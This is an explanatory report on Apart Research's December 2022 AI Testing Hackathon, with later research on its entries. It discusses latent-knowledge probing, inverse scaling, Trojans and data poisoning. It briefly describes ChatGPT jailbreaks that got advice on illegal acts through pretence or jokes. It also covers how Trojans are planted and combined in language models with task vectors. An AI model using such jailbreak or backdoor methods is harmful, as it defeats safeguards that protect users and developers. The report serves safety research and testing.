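# Apart Research's AI Testing Hackathon of December 2022

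## What was the AI Testing Hackathon, and what were participants asked to do?

The AI Testing Hackathon was a weekend research event that ran from 16 to 18 December 2022, online and at local sites. Its host, Apart Research, works on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Teams had two days to devise or try out a way of testing AI systems for safety failures and write up what they found. Apart Research counted 11 entries from 34 people. Two judges chose four winners and one honourable mention.

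By late 2022, Apart was publishing a weekly digest of AI safety research and building a website where people could post and pick up project ideas. Since the end of September, it had also been running hackathons under the name Alignment Jam. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.) The post that launched the website, *AI Safety Ideas*, described two routes for newcomers. They could take a part-time course with a small project at the end, or go to London or Berkeley for three months of full-time study and research. The second route excluded anyone who lacked the visa, money or time for it. Apart wanted to add open research that took little time and that people could do from anywhere.

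Apart held its first jam, which opened on 30 September 2022, partly to test the format. It wanted to learn whether hackathons could produce real research results and ideas, make participants more confident as researchers, and offer a scalable way into the field through interesting, well-defined problems. Fifteen people submitted seven projects. The second jam, in November, was about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The December event was the third.

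### Why testing

Most of the known entries concern language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and produces whole answers by repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into, for example, a chatbot that declines certain requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared.

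OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, just over two weeks before the hackathon. Apart covered the launch in its weekly updates, whose scripts are in the same file as its *Apart Newsletter #28*. On 2 December it reported that fairly simple attacks still got past the model's safeguards. A week later, ChatGPT had over a million users, and hundreds of people on Twitter were sharing "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. One way to get advice on illegal acts was to have the model pretend or joke.

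Apart's reasons for choosing the topic included ChatGPT and regulation. The EU AI Act was still a draft, and the US standards agency NIST was working on standards for AI; Apart expected both to make safety testing necessary. It also pointed to the spread of adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and Trojans (hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger). Apart thought that progress in automatic verification and in differential privacy, a technique for learning from data without exposing individual records, might lead towards provably safe systems.

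Apart's last reason was that AI safety researchers had written rather little about metrics and testing. It listed seven lines of work, and the list mostly supports the claim. Only two were ready-to-use test sets: TruthfulQA, which measures whether models give true answers, and the tasks of the inverse scaling project, which collected cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Redwood Research had a method for checking explanations of a network's behaviour. The rest was work in progress or argument, including an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who argued that testing AI is hard because a system may behave well under test and differently elsewhere, and because today's systems may be a poor guide to much more capable ones.

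### The task

Apart named four areas to work in: benchmarks, neural network verification, adversarial attacks, and safety environments for reinforcement learning. Verification, the most mathematical of these, means trying to prove something about a network's behavior on every input in a range, not just on the examples it has been run on. A typical goal is to prove that every image within some small distance ε of a given image x gets the same label as x. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and an environment is the simulated world in which the trials happen.

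Within those areas Apart suggested five projects:

- Build an adversarial benchmark out of the ChatGPT jailbreaks that people had been posting.
- Apply automated verification to neural networks, to check safety properties such as corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction and shutdown).
- Use new techniques to detect Trojans.
- Create a reinforcement-learning environment that exhibits a safety problem such as deceptive alignment, where good behaviour in training conceals a different goal.
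- Run existing tests on more models than anyone had tried them on.

The five suggestions vary widely in difficulty. A beginner with access to the models could make progress on the last one in an afternoon. The second involves verifying corrigibility, which has no agreed mathematical definition. A verifier can't prove anything without one, so a team that took the suggestion literally would have had to spend the weekend on the definition. None of the five involves testing against a legal requirement, even though regulation was among Apart's reasons for choosing the topic.

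Apart gave teams starter code and a reading list. The list included HELM, a very broad evaluation of language models, though Apart noted that only a few parts of it concerned safety. It also included GriddlyJS, a tool for building small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. Kran had come across GriddlyJS at the NeurIPS machine learning conference and wrote on 2 December that the hackathon might use it.

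### How the weekend ran

Apart had been mentioning the event in its updates for some time, but it did not post the call for participants on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, until Monday 12 December, four days before the start. The posting date comes from the links under *Results from the language model hackathon*. The call addressed mid-career professionals in particular, but anyone could take part, including people who could not program. Teams could have one to six members.

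The event was scheduled to open at six on Friday evening, Central European Time, with an introduction and a talk by Haydn Belfield, who writes on AI governance and had just won a prize from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for an article with Christian Ruhl. Belfield spoke about AI governance and why testing mattered at that moment. Esben Kran of Apart then gave a short talk on how to create safety benchmarks. Work began at seven, with free dinner at the jam sites. Questions, help and announcements were handled on Discord, a chat service, where volunteer mentors answered when they had time. At the first jam, Apart had used GatherTown, an online space where participants move around a map, for all of this. It worked badly for talks and questions, so Apart now kept it only as a workspace.

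Entries were due at six on Sunday evening, which gave teams 47 hours. Each team had to produce a PDF report and a five-minute presentation. Apart told prospective participants that people at its earlier hackathons had spent 16 hours on average, and some only a few. If the same held in December, the conclusions of a three-person team rest on roughly 50 hours of work in total.

Everyone who submitted an entry could vote on the others from Sunday to Wednesday. The judges then assessed the entries, and Apart scheduled an online prize ceremony for Thursday 22 December. The results post was published on 2 January 2023, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* list.

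Apart had announced three jam sites, at the École normale supérieure in Paris, Delft University of Technology and Aarhus University, and said that others might join. After the event, it reported five: Paris, Mexico City, Aarhus, "Netherlands" and Oxford. The Dutch site was presumably Delft, which would make Mexico City and Oxford the late additions. Apart published no headcount for any site. Site organisers could also compete, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whom Apart thanked for organising a site, was on one of the winning teams.

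### How many took part

Sixty-three people signed up and 34 (54 per cent) submitted something. The first jam had 29 signups and 15 participants (52 per cent), although Apart had asked people to sign up only if they expected to come. So losing about half of the signups was normal for these events. The December figures don't separate people who never turned up from people who started and gave up. The second group would be more interesting, because Apart hoped the format would draw newcomers into research.

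The November jam was much larger. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* page lists 25 entries, and Apart reported 147 participants in its update of 18 November. That is nearly six people per entry, which suggests that the 147 includes people who signed up but submitted nothing. The number of entries is the safer comparison, and it rose from seven to 25 and then fell to 11 over the series. Apart had expected a quiet weekend, and in the call it mentioned end-of-year deadlines and Christmas as reasons to expect that most people would join online.

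Apart withheld one December entry as an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Its wording, "11 final entries (1 omitted due to info hazards)", could mean either that ten of the 11 entries are public or that 11 are public and a twelfth was withheld. The results post opens by mentioning 11 projects by 34 participants, which doesn't settle the question. Apart did not describe the entry or say who decided to withhold it. It had already raised a similar concern in *AI Safety Ideas*, where it listed among the risks of open research that newcomers might discover something that advances AI capabilities and not be careful enough to contain it.

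### How the judges decided

Belfield and Kran, the two opening speakers, were also the judges. For the first jam, Apart had planned for judges to score each project from 1 to 10 on qualities such as novelty, generality and reproducibility. It had said that a statistical test on 200 or more prompts might earn a top mark for generality. The call for the December event described the judging steps but did not include such a scale.

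Most of what is known about the judges' decision comes from an exchange under the results post. A reader remarked that it would have been more helpful to see the two judges' opinions separately. According to the reply, the judges had ranked the entries separately, found that they agreed on the top four and the honourable mention, and then worked on the comments together.

The judges' agreement is better evidence than a joint verdict would have been. Two people picking five of the 11 entries at random would have a 1 in 462 chance of choosing the same five. But the judges may have agreed because a few entries were much more finished than the rest, rather than because both examined the research closely and came to the same view of it. The community vote was also scheduled before the judging, and could have made their rankings more alike if both had seen it. Apart did not say what part the vote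 played. The published comments are joint and only a few friendly sentences each, so they don't show any disagreement the judges had about a particular project.

The prizes totaled $2,200, up from $2,000 at the first jam. Apart had advertised that participants could win up to $1,000, but it did not publish how it divided the money, and it listed the winners in the results post without numbering them. The project listed first, on whether a model's internal sense of true and false extends to ambiguous moral cases, probably took first place, since Apart referred to its team in early January as "the winners".

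### What participants said afterwards

In Apart's survey after the event, participants' stated likelihood of working on AI safety had risen by 10 percentage points. *Results from the language model hackathon* reports a rise of 12.5 per cent after the first jam. Participants put their likelihood of recommending the event to friends and colleagues at 8 out of 10, and their written comments were generally positive, most of all about the starter resources.

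These figures support few conclusions. Apart published neither the number of respondents nor the starting level for the 10-point change, and a move from 10 to 20 per cent means something different from a move from 80 to 90. The people most likely to fill in a hackathon's survey are those who finished and enjoyed it, and they were answering the organisation that had just run the event. It is also unclear whether Apart asked the question before and after, or only at the end, with participants estimating their own change. Most importantly, the figures record intentions stated in the days after an exciting event. Only a follow-up months later could show whether anyone acted on them, and Apart reported none.

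### The other entries

Besides the five honoured projects, the submission feed lists three more entries, each with a few lines of description. One team set out to measure how much noise it takes to make a network misclassify an image. Another worked on balancing parentheses, the task of matching every opening bracket in a string with a closing one, which the team described as relevant and still unsolved. The third entry, by an entrant named Giles, was based on the expectation that companies will connect language models to other AI systems and software and use the models as a friendly front end.

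The feed also contains *Benchmarking Number Comprehension Conflation*, a report by Kran, Belfield and their colleague Sabrina Zaki. It is dated the opening day and has the heading of a hackathon report, so it was almost certainly a sample for the teams to imitate. The feed is missing one of the four winners, Alex Foote's project on how a model's prediction errors change during training. That makes eight known entries, or nine if Apart counted its own sample among the 11.

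Foote and Giles had also entered the November hackathon, where Foote won first prize. An H. Mannering on one of the winning December teams is probably the Harvey Mannering on the November list.

Trojan detection is the only one of the five suggestions that clearly matches a known entry, a winning project that built a small collection of models containing Trojans and tried detection methods on it. The image-noise project comes closest to verification, because verifiers of image classifiers try to bound the smallest change that flips a network's answer. No known entry built a reinforcement-learning environment, despite GriddlyJS, and none made a benchmark out of ChatGPT jailbreaks, the first idea on Apart's list and the one with the most raw material available that month. The honoured benchmark instead measured how fast a model's performance falls when someone fine-tunes it on wrong answers.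 No known entry exactly matched the suggestion to run existing tests on more models. One winning team wrote its own tasks for GPT-3, and the team listed first applied an existing method for reading a model's internal state to new data.

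## What did the two projects that looked inside language models find?

Two of the winning entries tried to find out what a language model has learned without relying on the text it writes. Agatha Duzan, Matthieu David and Jonathan Claybrough read a model's internal state and concluded that a method for finding what a model represents as true also works in ambiguous moral cases. Alex Foote tracked a model's prediction errors during training and found a small set of words and word fragments that became easier to predict just as most others became harder. This account relies on the abstracts and one figure caption in Apart Research's results post, which don't identify the models or include sample sizes or scores.

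### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The first team used Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that had come out that same month. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from a worry about training. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters can't spot. If the model still carries some internal record of what is true, it might be possible to read that record directly. CCS tries to do so without anyone telling it which answers are right:

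1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, one per answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both and record its activations, the numbers its internal units take on. The model itself doesn't change.
3. Normalise. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
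4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability p that the statement is true. Training makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Three invented pairs show how this works out:

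| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss | Averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the probe rates both a statement and its negation as very likely true. These ratings contradict each other and the loss is high, but the averaged output is 0.5, the same as for a probe that gives each a probability of 0.5.

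Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with the correct labels scored 83.7 per cent. CCS also remained accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8. But all these questions had definite answers. The paper's suggestions for future work included calibrating the probabilities and handling cases where answers "aren't clear-cut". Duzan, David and Claybrough took up the cases without clear-cut answers.

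### The test on moral scenarios

ETHICS is a dataset for testing models' moral judgement. In its commonsense part, models judge whether what someone did was wrong. The team used clear-cut items, with an answer of 0 or 1, and ambiguous ones, which it treated as 0.5. According to the figure caption, the probe's outputs split into two groups on the clear-cut items and formed a single flattened bell curve on the ambiguous ones. The team concluded that CCS "seems to generalize well in ambiguous situations", though Apart Research's one-line summary left out "seems". The team also thought CCS might reveal a model's latent knowledge of other concepts. The judges called the project "very good" and a useful direct test of how easy latent knowledge is to extract. They thought it could lead to a benchmark built from the clear and ambiguous items.

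This pattern could come from a model that represents moral ambiguity or from a probe that works only on the clear cases. An output near 0.5 might mean that the model represents the two sides as even, that the scenario was too long or odd for it to classify, or that the probe tracks some property the scenario lacks. If the figure shows averaged outputs, it could also contain incoherent pairs like the one in the last row of the table. Plotting p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) separately would show whether it does. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) raises the general problem that, without calibration, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.5 reflects real uncertainty in the model or a weak probe.

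A more mundane weakness is that the caption compares clear-cut *training* items with ambiguous *test* items. The loss pushes outputs on the training items towards 0 and 1 whatever those items are about, especially when there are few of them. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) points out that probing datasets can easily have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, in which case a linear probe can fit almost any split of its training data. The obvious control, which the caption doesn't mention, is a batch of clear-cut items that the probe has never seen. If the outputs on those flattened too, the figure would show overfitting rather than an effect of ambiguity.

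The project's work was also hard to check. A reader commented under the results post that the project's GitHub repository appeared to be empty, and the post's link to the code was marked "needs updating".

### Does CCS find knowledge at all?

The team's conclusion also depends on CCS finding what the model takes to be true, an assumption that later research has challenged. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It would give 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Every pair would then add up to one and contain a zero, so the loss would be exactly zero.

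The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and trained CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes recovered her opinion instead of the review's. CCS seems to pick up whatever stands out most, which in moral scenarios could be how unpleasant the wording is. A probe for unpleasantness might well produce two peaks on clear-cut cases and no clear separation on the rest.

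*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method by adding a clustering step to the normalisation, to remove other prominent features as well as the final "Yes" or "No". Schouten and Bloem studied when CCS works. On one layer of Llama-2-7b, with 30 random starting points per dataset, probes read at the answer word were 99 or 100 per cent accurate on simple comparisons and on statements about where cities are. On two harder reasoning datasets, they were 59 and 54 per cent accurate, little better than chance. The analysis is also relevant to the ETHICS figure. Along a direction in which the activations barely vary, every output is close to 0.5, so the outputs for a statement and its negation add up to about one whether or not the direction tracks truth. The second term of the loss discourages such directions, but a direction that varies a lot across clear-cut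 items may still vary little across ambiguous ones.

CCS has done poorly in other tests too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it scored 67, 63 and 53 per cent on three benchmarks, even with the best layer chosen for it, while a newer method that also needs no labels scored 77, 90.9 and 68. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports on 100 CCS training runs, 70 of which scored at least 90 per cent on general factual questions with no conversation beforehand. After longer conversations, those 70 often did worse than chance on the same kind of question.

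These results don't show that models lack internal knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes could still usually recover the right answer from these models' activations, and the best method was trained on labeled contrast pairs. CCS is weaker because it doesn't use labels. It often finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, but it can find another difference if that one is more prominent, and this error can't be detected from the loss.

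### Do models represent ambiguity?

More direct tests appeared in late 2026. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) collected ambiguous sentences and unambiguous rewrites of them. They subtracted the average activation of the clear versions from that of the ambiguous ones to get a direction. They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model classified sentences as ambiguous or clear. This shifted the model's output more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, though the effect was weak. This kind of experiment is better evidence than a flat histogram because it tests how changing the internal state affects the output.

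*U-Space* (2026) applies the same subtraction to word problems. In one pair, a morning van and an evening van hold different numbers of crates, and the question either names the van that was three-quarters full or just calls it "it". The words decoded from the difference between the two kinds of prompt included "ambiguous", "uncertainties" and "questionable". There were only 12 pairs, but the words weren't chosen in advance.

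So models probably represent some kinds of ambiguity, which makes the hackathon team's reading more plausible than it was in 2022. But both studies concern wording that can be read in two ways, and people may disagree about the verdict in a moral dilemma even when its wording is clear. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) adds that ambiguity in the world may not match ambiguity for a particular model, since two models may have access to different subsets of the valid answers. An ETHICS item that people find ambiguous could be easy for the model to judge, and then 0.5 would be the wrong output.

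A truth probe may be the wrong tool for detecting ambiguity anyway. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements that were neither, such as one placing an invented city in an invented country. They found a third internal signal, separate from those for true and false. Ordinary two-way probes often classified the "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. Statements about invented cities differ from moral dilemmas, but the result suggests looking for ambiguity as a separate signal instead of expecting it halfway between true and false.

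### Following groups of tokens through training

Foote's project, *Investigating Training Dynamics via Token Loss Trajectories*, used the probabilities a model assigns to tokens at many points in its training, not the model's activations. A token is a word or word fragment, and token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

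Evaluations usually report one average over a whole dataset at the end of training. Foote built tools that group tokens by any function the user chooses, such as whether a token has occurred earlier in the text. The tools then compute each group's mean loss at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Plotting the means gives one curve per group.

Foote used the tools on the period of training when induction heads develop. An induction head is a component that continues repeated patterns. If "Alma Okafor" has appeared earlier in a text, the head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Alma" comes up. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form just as models suddenly get better at using earlier text, and that the change shows up as a bump in the training loss.

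The one specific finding in the abstract is that, during a spike in the loss, the loss rose on most tokens but fell on a small set. An average can hide this. In an invented example, the loss on 90 per cent of tokens rises from 2.0 to 2.4, while the loss on the other 10 per cent falls from 3.0 to 2.5. The overall mean rises from 2.1 to 2.41, so anyone watching only the mean would conclude that the model had got worse and would miss the considerable improvement on a tenth of the tokens.

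A contrary minority is less surprising than it sounds, though, because some tokens would move against the spike even if the disturbance were random. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. If something in training takes probability away from the right answers, other tokens gain it, and in some places one of those will be the right answer. The finding would be more interesting if the contrary tokens had something in common, or if the same ones behaved the same way in a second training run, but the abstract doesn't report either.

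Other research offers encouraging evidence of repeatability. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) followed a million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often jumped or dropped suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run. In the OLMo-2 models trained for *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, however, individual curves were varied and often noisy, and the familiar smooth decline in loss appeared only after averaging over many tokens. The two results are compatible, since a noisy curve can still jump at the same place in every run, but they make it risky to draw strong conclusions from a small set of tokens around one spike.

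Foote's method shows when in training a change occurs and which tokens it affects, but not why it occurs. *Language model scaling laws and zero-sum learning* offers one possible cause of opposite movements. It proposes that different tokens come to require opposing adjustments, so the model can't improve on one without getting worse on another. However, that hypothesis is meant to explain why progress slows during training, and a brief spike may have a different cause. To find the mechanism, researchers would need to compare the checkpoints before and after the spike, disable components one at a time, and see which ones the contrary tokens depend on.

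A group defined in advance has a clear meaning, but someone has to think of it first. *Loss in the Crowd* describes the reverse approach of clustering examples whose loss changes in similar ways and then looking for what they share. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues used differences between tokens' loss patterns to develop a new language model, Rho-1.

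The hackathon judges praised Foote's entry for finding places to apply interpretability tools, and suggested developing it into a testing suite. A testing suite would need a standard to test against, such as the range of curves that a group of tokens normally follows across several healthy training runs. A departure from that range could then count as a failure.

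## What did the projects on model size, Trojans and bad training data find?

The remaining two winners dealt with model size and Trojans, and the honourable mention dealt with bad training data. None of the three abstracts contains a score, so most of the evidence on these questions comes from later research.

### Tasks that larger models do worse

Developers usually improve language models by giving them more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more training data and more computation. In inverse scaling, performance on a task instead gets worse as models grow. In U-shaped scaling, it gets worse at first and then recovers at larger sizes.

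*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of hindsight neglect, a task in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, its average result over many repetitions. Suppose a player accepts a one-in-ten chance of winning £200 and a nine-in-ten chance of losing £100, and happens to win. The expected value is 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 100 = −£70, so the bet was bad even though the player won. The prompt begins with correctly solved examples in which the good bets win and the bad ones lose. A model can get these right by looking only at the outcome, but this shortcut fails on the final question. Models start out near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10²² operations of training computation, which suggests that they have picked up the wrong rule.

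The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, had closed seven weeks before the hackathon. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, it ran for four months and drew over 80 submissions. The organisers gave 11 third prizes but no grand prize, because they saw no robust problem of major long-term importance. Given those results, a claim of inverse scaling after a weekend's work needs good evidence.

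D. Chipping, J. Harding, H. Mannering and P. Selvaraj looked for inverse scaling in GPT-3 with three kinds of task: counting letters in a string, drawing conclusions from several connected premises, and solving simple equations with more than one operator. Invented examples are "How many times does *a* occur in *banana palm*?", "Every blue box is heavy and every heavy box is on the floor; where is the blue box?" and "What is 3 + 4 × 2?" Letter counting is awkward for a language model because it can receive a whole word as a single token. Solving the equation from left to right gives a tempting but wrong answer, 14.

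Apart's two accounts of the result don't match. In its summary, Apart Research reported "incidental inverse scaling" on one task and U-shaped scaling on another. The judges praised "two relatively good inversely scaling phenomena" and thought the third task might work with some reframing. The abstract of *Counting Letters, Chaining Premises & Solving Equations* on the submission page gives no results, and neither Apart nor the judges said which task produced which curve. Perhaps the judges counted the U-shape as inverse scaling because its first part falls. If so, the summary is more exact, and the team found only one example of inverse scaling.

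A single model's score can determine which of the two shapes appears. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four main sizes at the time. Imagine that they score 60, 50, 40 and 55 per cent, from smallest to largest, on 100 questions. The first three scores look like inverse scaling, but all four look like a U. The standard error of the difference between the last two scores is about 7 points, so the 15-point rise is only about twice what chance alone would typically produce. Reframing the third task would carry a similar risk. If a team tries enough wordings, one will probably show a downward trend by luck, so the team would need fresh questions to confirm it. The judges asked for more tests of how general the results were.

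### Inverse scaling since 2022

Performance that declines steadily as models grow now looks rarer than it did in December 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the prize, reports that some trends reversed at larger sizes, in both directions, so trends in smaller models are a less reliable guide to larger ones. Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found that many of the prize's downward curves were U-shaped. They also found that giving a model one solved example, or prompting it to reason step by step, could reduce some of the failures.

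Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent count of inverse scaling in *On the Limits of Scale*, which covers models that take images as well as text. They gave 19 models from four families 29,386 questions from standard benchmarks and compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask. For each pair, they subtracted the number of questions only the larger model got right from the number only the smaller one got right. They counted a difference of 5 or more, on a subtask with at least 20 questions, as inverse scaling. On 150 jigsaw questions, for instance, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 44 right that its 32-billion-parameter relative got wrong, while the larger model got 11 right that the smaller one got wrong, so the smaller model led by 22 percentage points.

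They found 375 such cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 per cent. Some are probably noise, since only 133 had a p-value below 0.05, even before correction for the number of comparisons. But the largest gaps are hard to explain as noise, and 13 subtasks showed the effect in at least three of the four families. In 87 per cent of the affected combinations of family and subtask, accuracy went up and down as size increased instead of falling steadily, so a U-shape on one of the hackathon tasks would be quite ordinary.

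Prompts also affect how large and small models compare. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 text models on 1,485 benchmark problems and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then asked a subset of the models to answer briefly, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy on the selected problems rose by 26.3 percentage points and the small models' fell by 3.1, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models moved ahead on the school mathematics problems, but the gap stayed about the same on a reading task.

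Part of that improvement may come from selection, because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly, and almost any change of prompt would probably correct a few answers. But selection alone can't easily explain a change of 26 points when the small models' results barely changed. Large models seem to get some of these questions wrong because they write too much, and a team that tried only one prompt per task could mistake that for a limit on what the models can do.

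### A small collection of models with Trojans

Clément Dumas, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Liam Imadache worked on Trojans, which are failures that someone plants deliberately. For example, a spam filter with a Trojan might work perfectly except that it lets through every message containing a certain odd phrase. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, because testers would have no reason to try the phrase.

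The team wrote that researchers had studied Trojans extensively in computer vision, but that language models were easy targets too. Most detection methods worked by analysing and cleaning the training data. Such methods are little help to someone who downloads a finished model, since the data seldom comes with it. The team also saw no accessible, easy-to-use benchmark for testing attacks and detectors, so it made a small one.

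This last claim was a little too strong. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. The US intelligence research agency IARPA had also been running a programme called TrojAI since 2020, with public datasets and a public leaderboard. But the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), dates its work on large language models from the release of Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, so the team had found a real gap for those models.

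The team re-created Trojans from the literature and used them to test some existing and new detection techniques. It released a notebook with its code, along with several models whose Trojans it did not explain. It offered 50 euros to the first person to propose a method for finding the trigger, and nobody claimed the money in the comments under the results post. Keeping the trigger secret was a good choice, because a designer who knows it can adjust a detector until it succeeds, and that success would not show whether the detector works on an unfamiliar model.

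The judges were impressed by the number of papers the team had replicated and by its use of task vectors. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, which are the bulk of its parameters:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

If a model has only two weights, 1.0 and 0.5, fine-tuning one copy to summarise might change them to 1.3 and 0.5. The change, (0.3, 0), is called a task vector. Fine-tuning another copy to translate might change the weights to 1.0 and 0.2, which gives the task vector (0, −0.3). Adding both vectors to the original weights produces a model with weights 1.3 and 0.2, which may be able to do both jobs without further training. This works less well if the two jobs change the same weights in opposite directions. The team used this arithmetic to combine Trojans in one model, so a defender who finds one trigger can't assume it is the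 only one.

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) calculated the difference between a model with a Trojan and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and weakened the Trojan by subtracting this difference. They then used a difference calculated from a simple Trojan of their own to weaken other Trojans that the defender knew nothing about. They experimented on image models made by combining several fine-tuned versions, so the defence may not work on language models.

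### Are attacks still ahead of defences?

The judges agreed with the team's conclusion that Trojan attacks were far ahead of defences. A weekend's trial of a few detectors is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the much larger TrojAI programme reached a similar conclusion.

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways of checking a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on smaller models, but in large ones a Trojan's traces become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the task in the 50-euro challenge, works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, although it takes a lot of computation. Nobody can reliably remove a Trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance, and the report describes large language models as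 a "security crisis".

Trojans are hard to detect in language models largely because there are so many possible triggers. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, and its method starts by filtering tokens to reduce the number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, triggers of exactly three tokens, and checking a million a second would take about four years. Even that estimate assumes the trigger is a fixed string, but newer attacks can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

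TrojAI also found what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit even though nobody planted them. For example, a model may have learned to associate cows with grass. Natural Trojans complicate any benchmark like the hackathon team's. If only the planted triggers count as correct, a detector that finds a natural Trojan is penalized for a false alarm, even though it has found a real fault.

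Others have since released the kind of material for testing detectors that the team said was lacking. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) gave entrants a large language model containing thousands of Trojans and asked them to find the triggers. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a public set of fine-tuned Llama 2 models, a known percentage of which contain Trojans. There is now a shortage of detectors that work on large models.

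### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

An attacker can also do damage without a trigger through data poisoning, which means putting wrong or malicious examples into a model's training data. Jan Wehner, Joep Storm, Tijmen van Graft and Jaouad Hidayat considered a model that keeps learning while in use and is fed bad data by malicious people. Their benchmark, *This Is Fine(-tuning)* or TIF, uses existing tests of arithmetic, spotting translation errors and judging how closely phrases are related. It fine-tunes a model on wrong answers to one of these tasks, varying their share of the fine-tuning data, and measures how far the model's performance on that task falls. A smaller fall means the model is more robust.

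The judges liked the focus on how performance falls off, but thought the approach would be hard to generalise without making a new benchmark for every task.

Apart's summary described TIF as a test of how quickly models become "misaligned", but it measures only how well a model does the task it is being trained on. A model that has learned to answer 13 to 7 + 5 has become less accurate, and it may be doing exactly what its training examples showed. Misalignment concerns what a system pursues or is willing to do, such as helping with a crime, and this can change while accuracy holds up. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses the known problem that fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can remove a model's safety training, even if the data contains nothing harmful. A developer could see the model improve at its task and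 not notice the loss. Training on wrong answers might likewise affect behaviour outside the task, which TIF would not detect.

Fraser and colleagues also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could noticeably change safety test results. The finding is about safety scores, not accuracy, but it is a reason to repeat each TIF run several times before ranking models.

### A model that always answers 42

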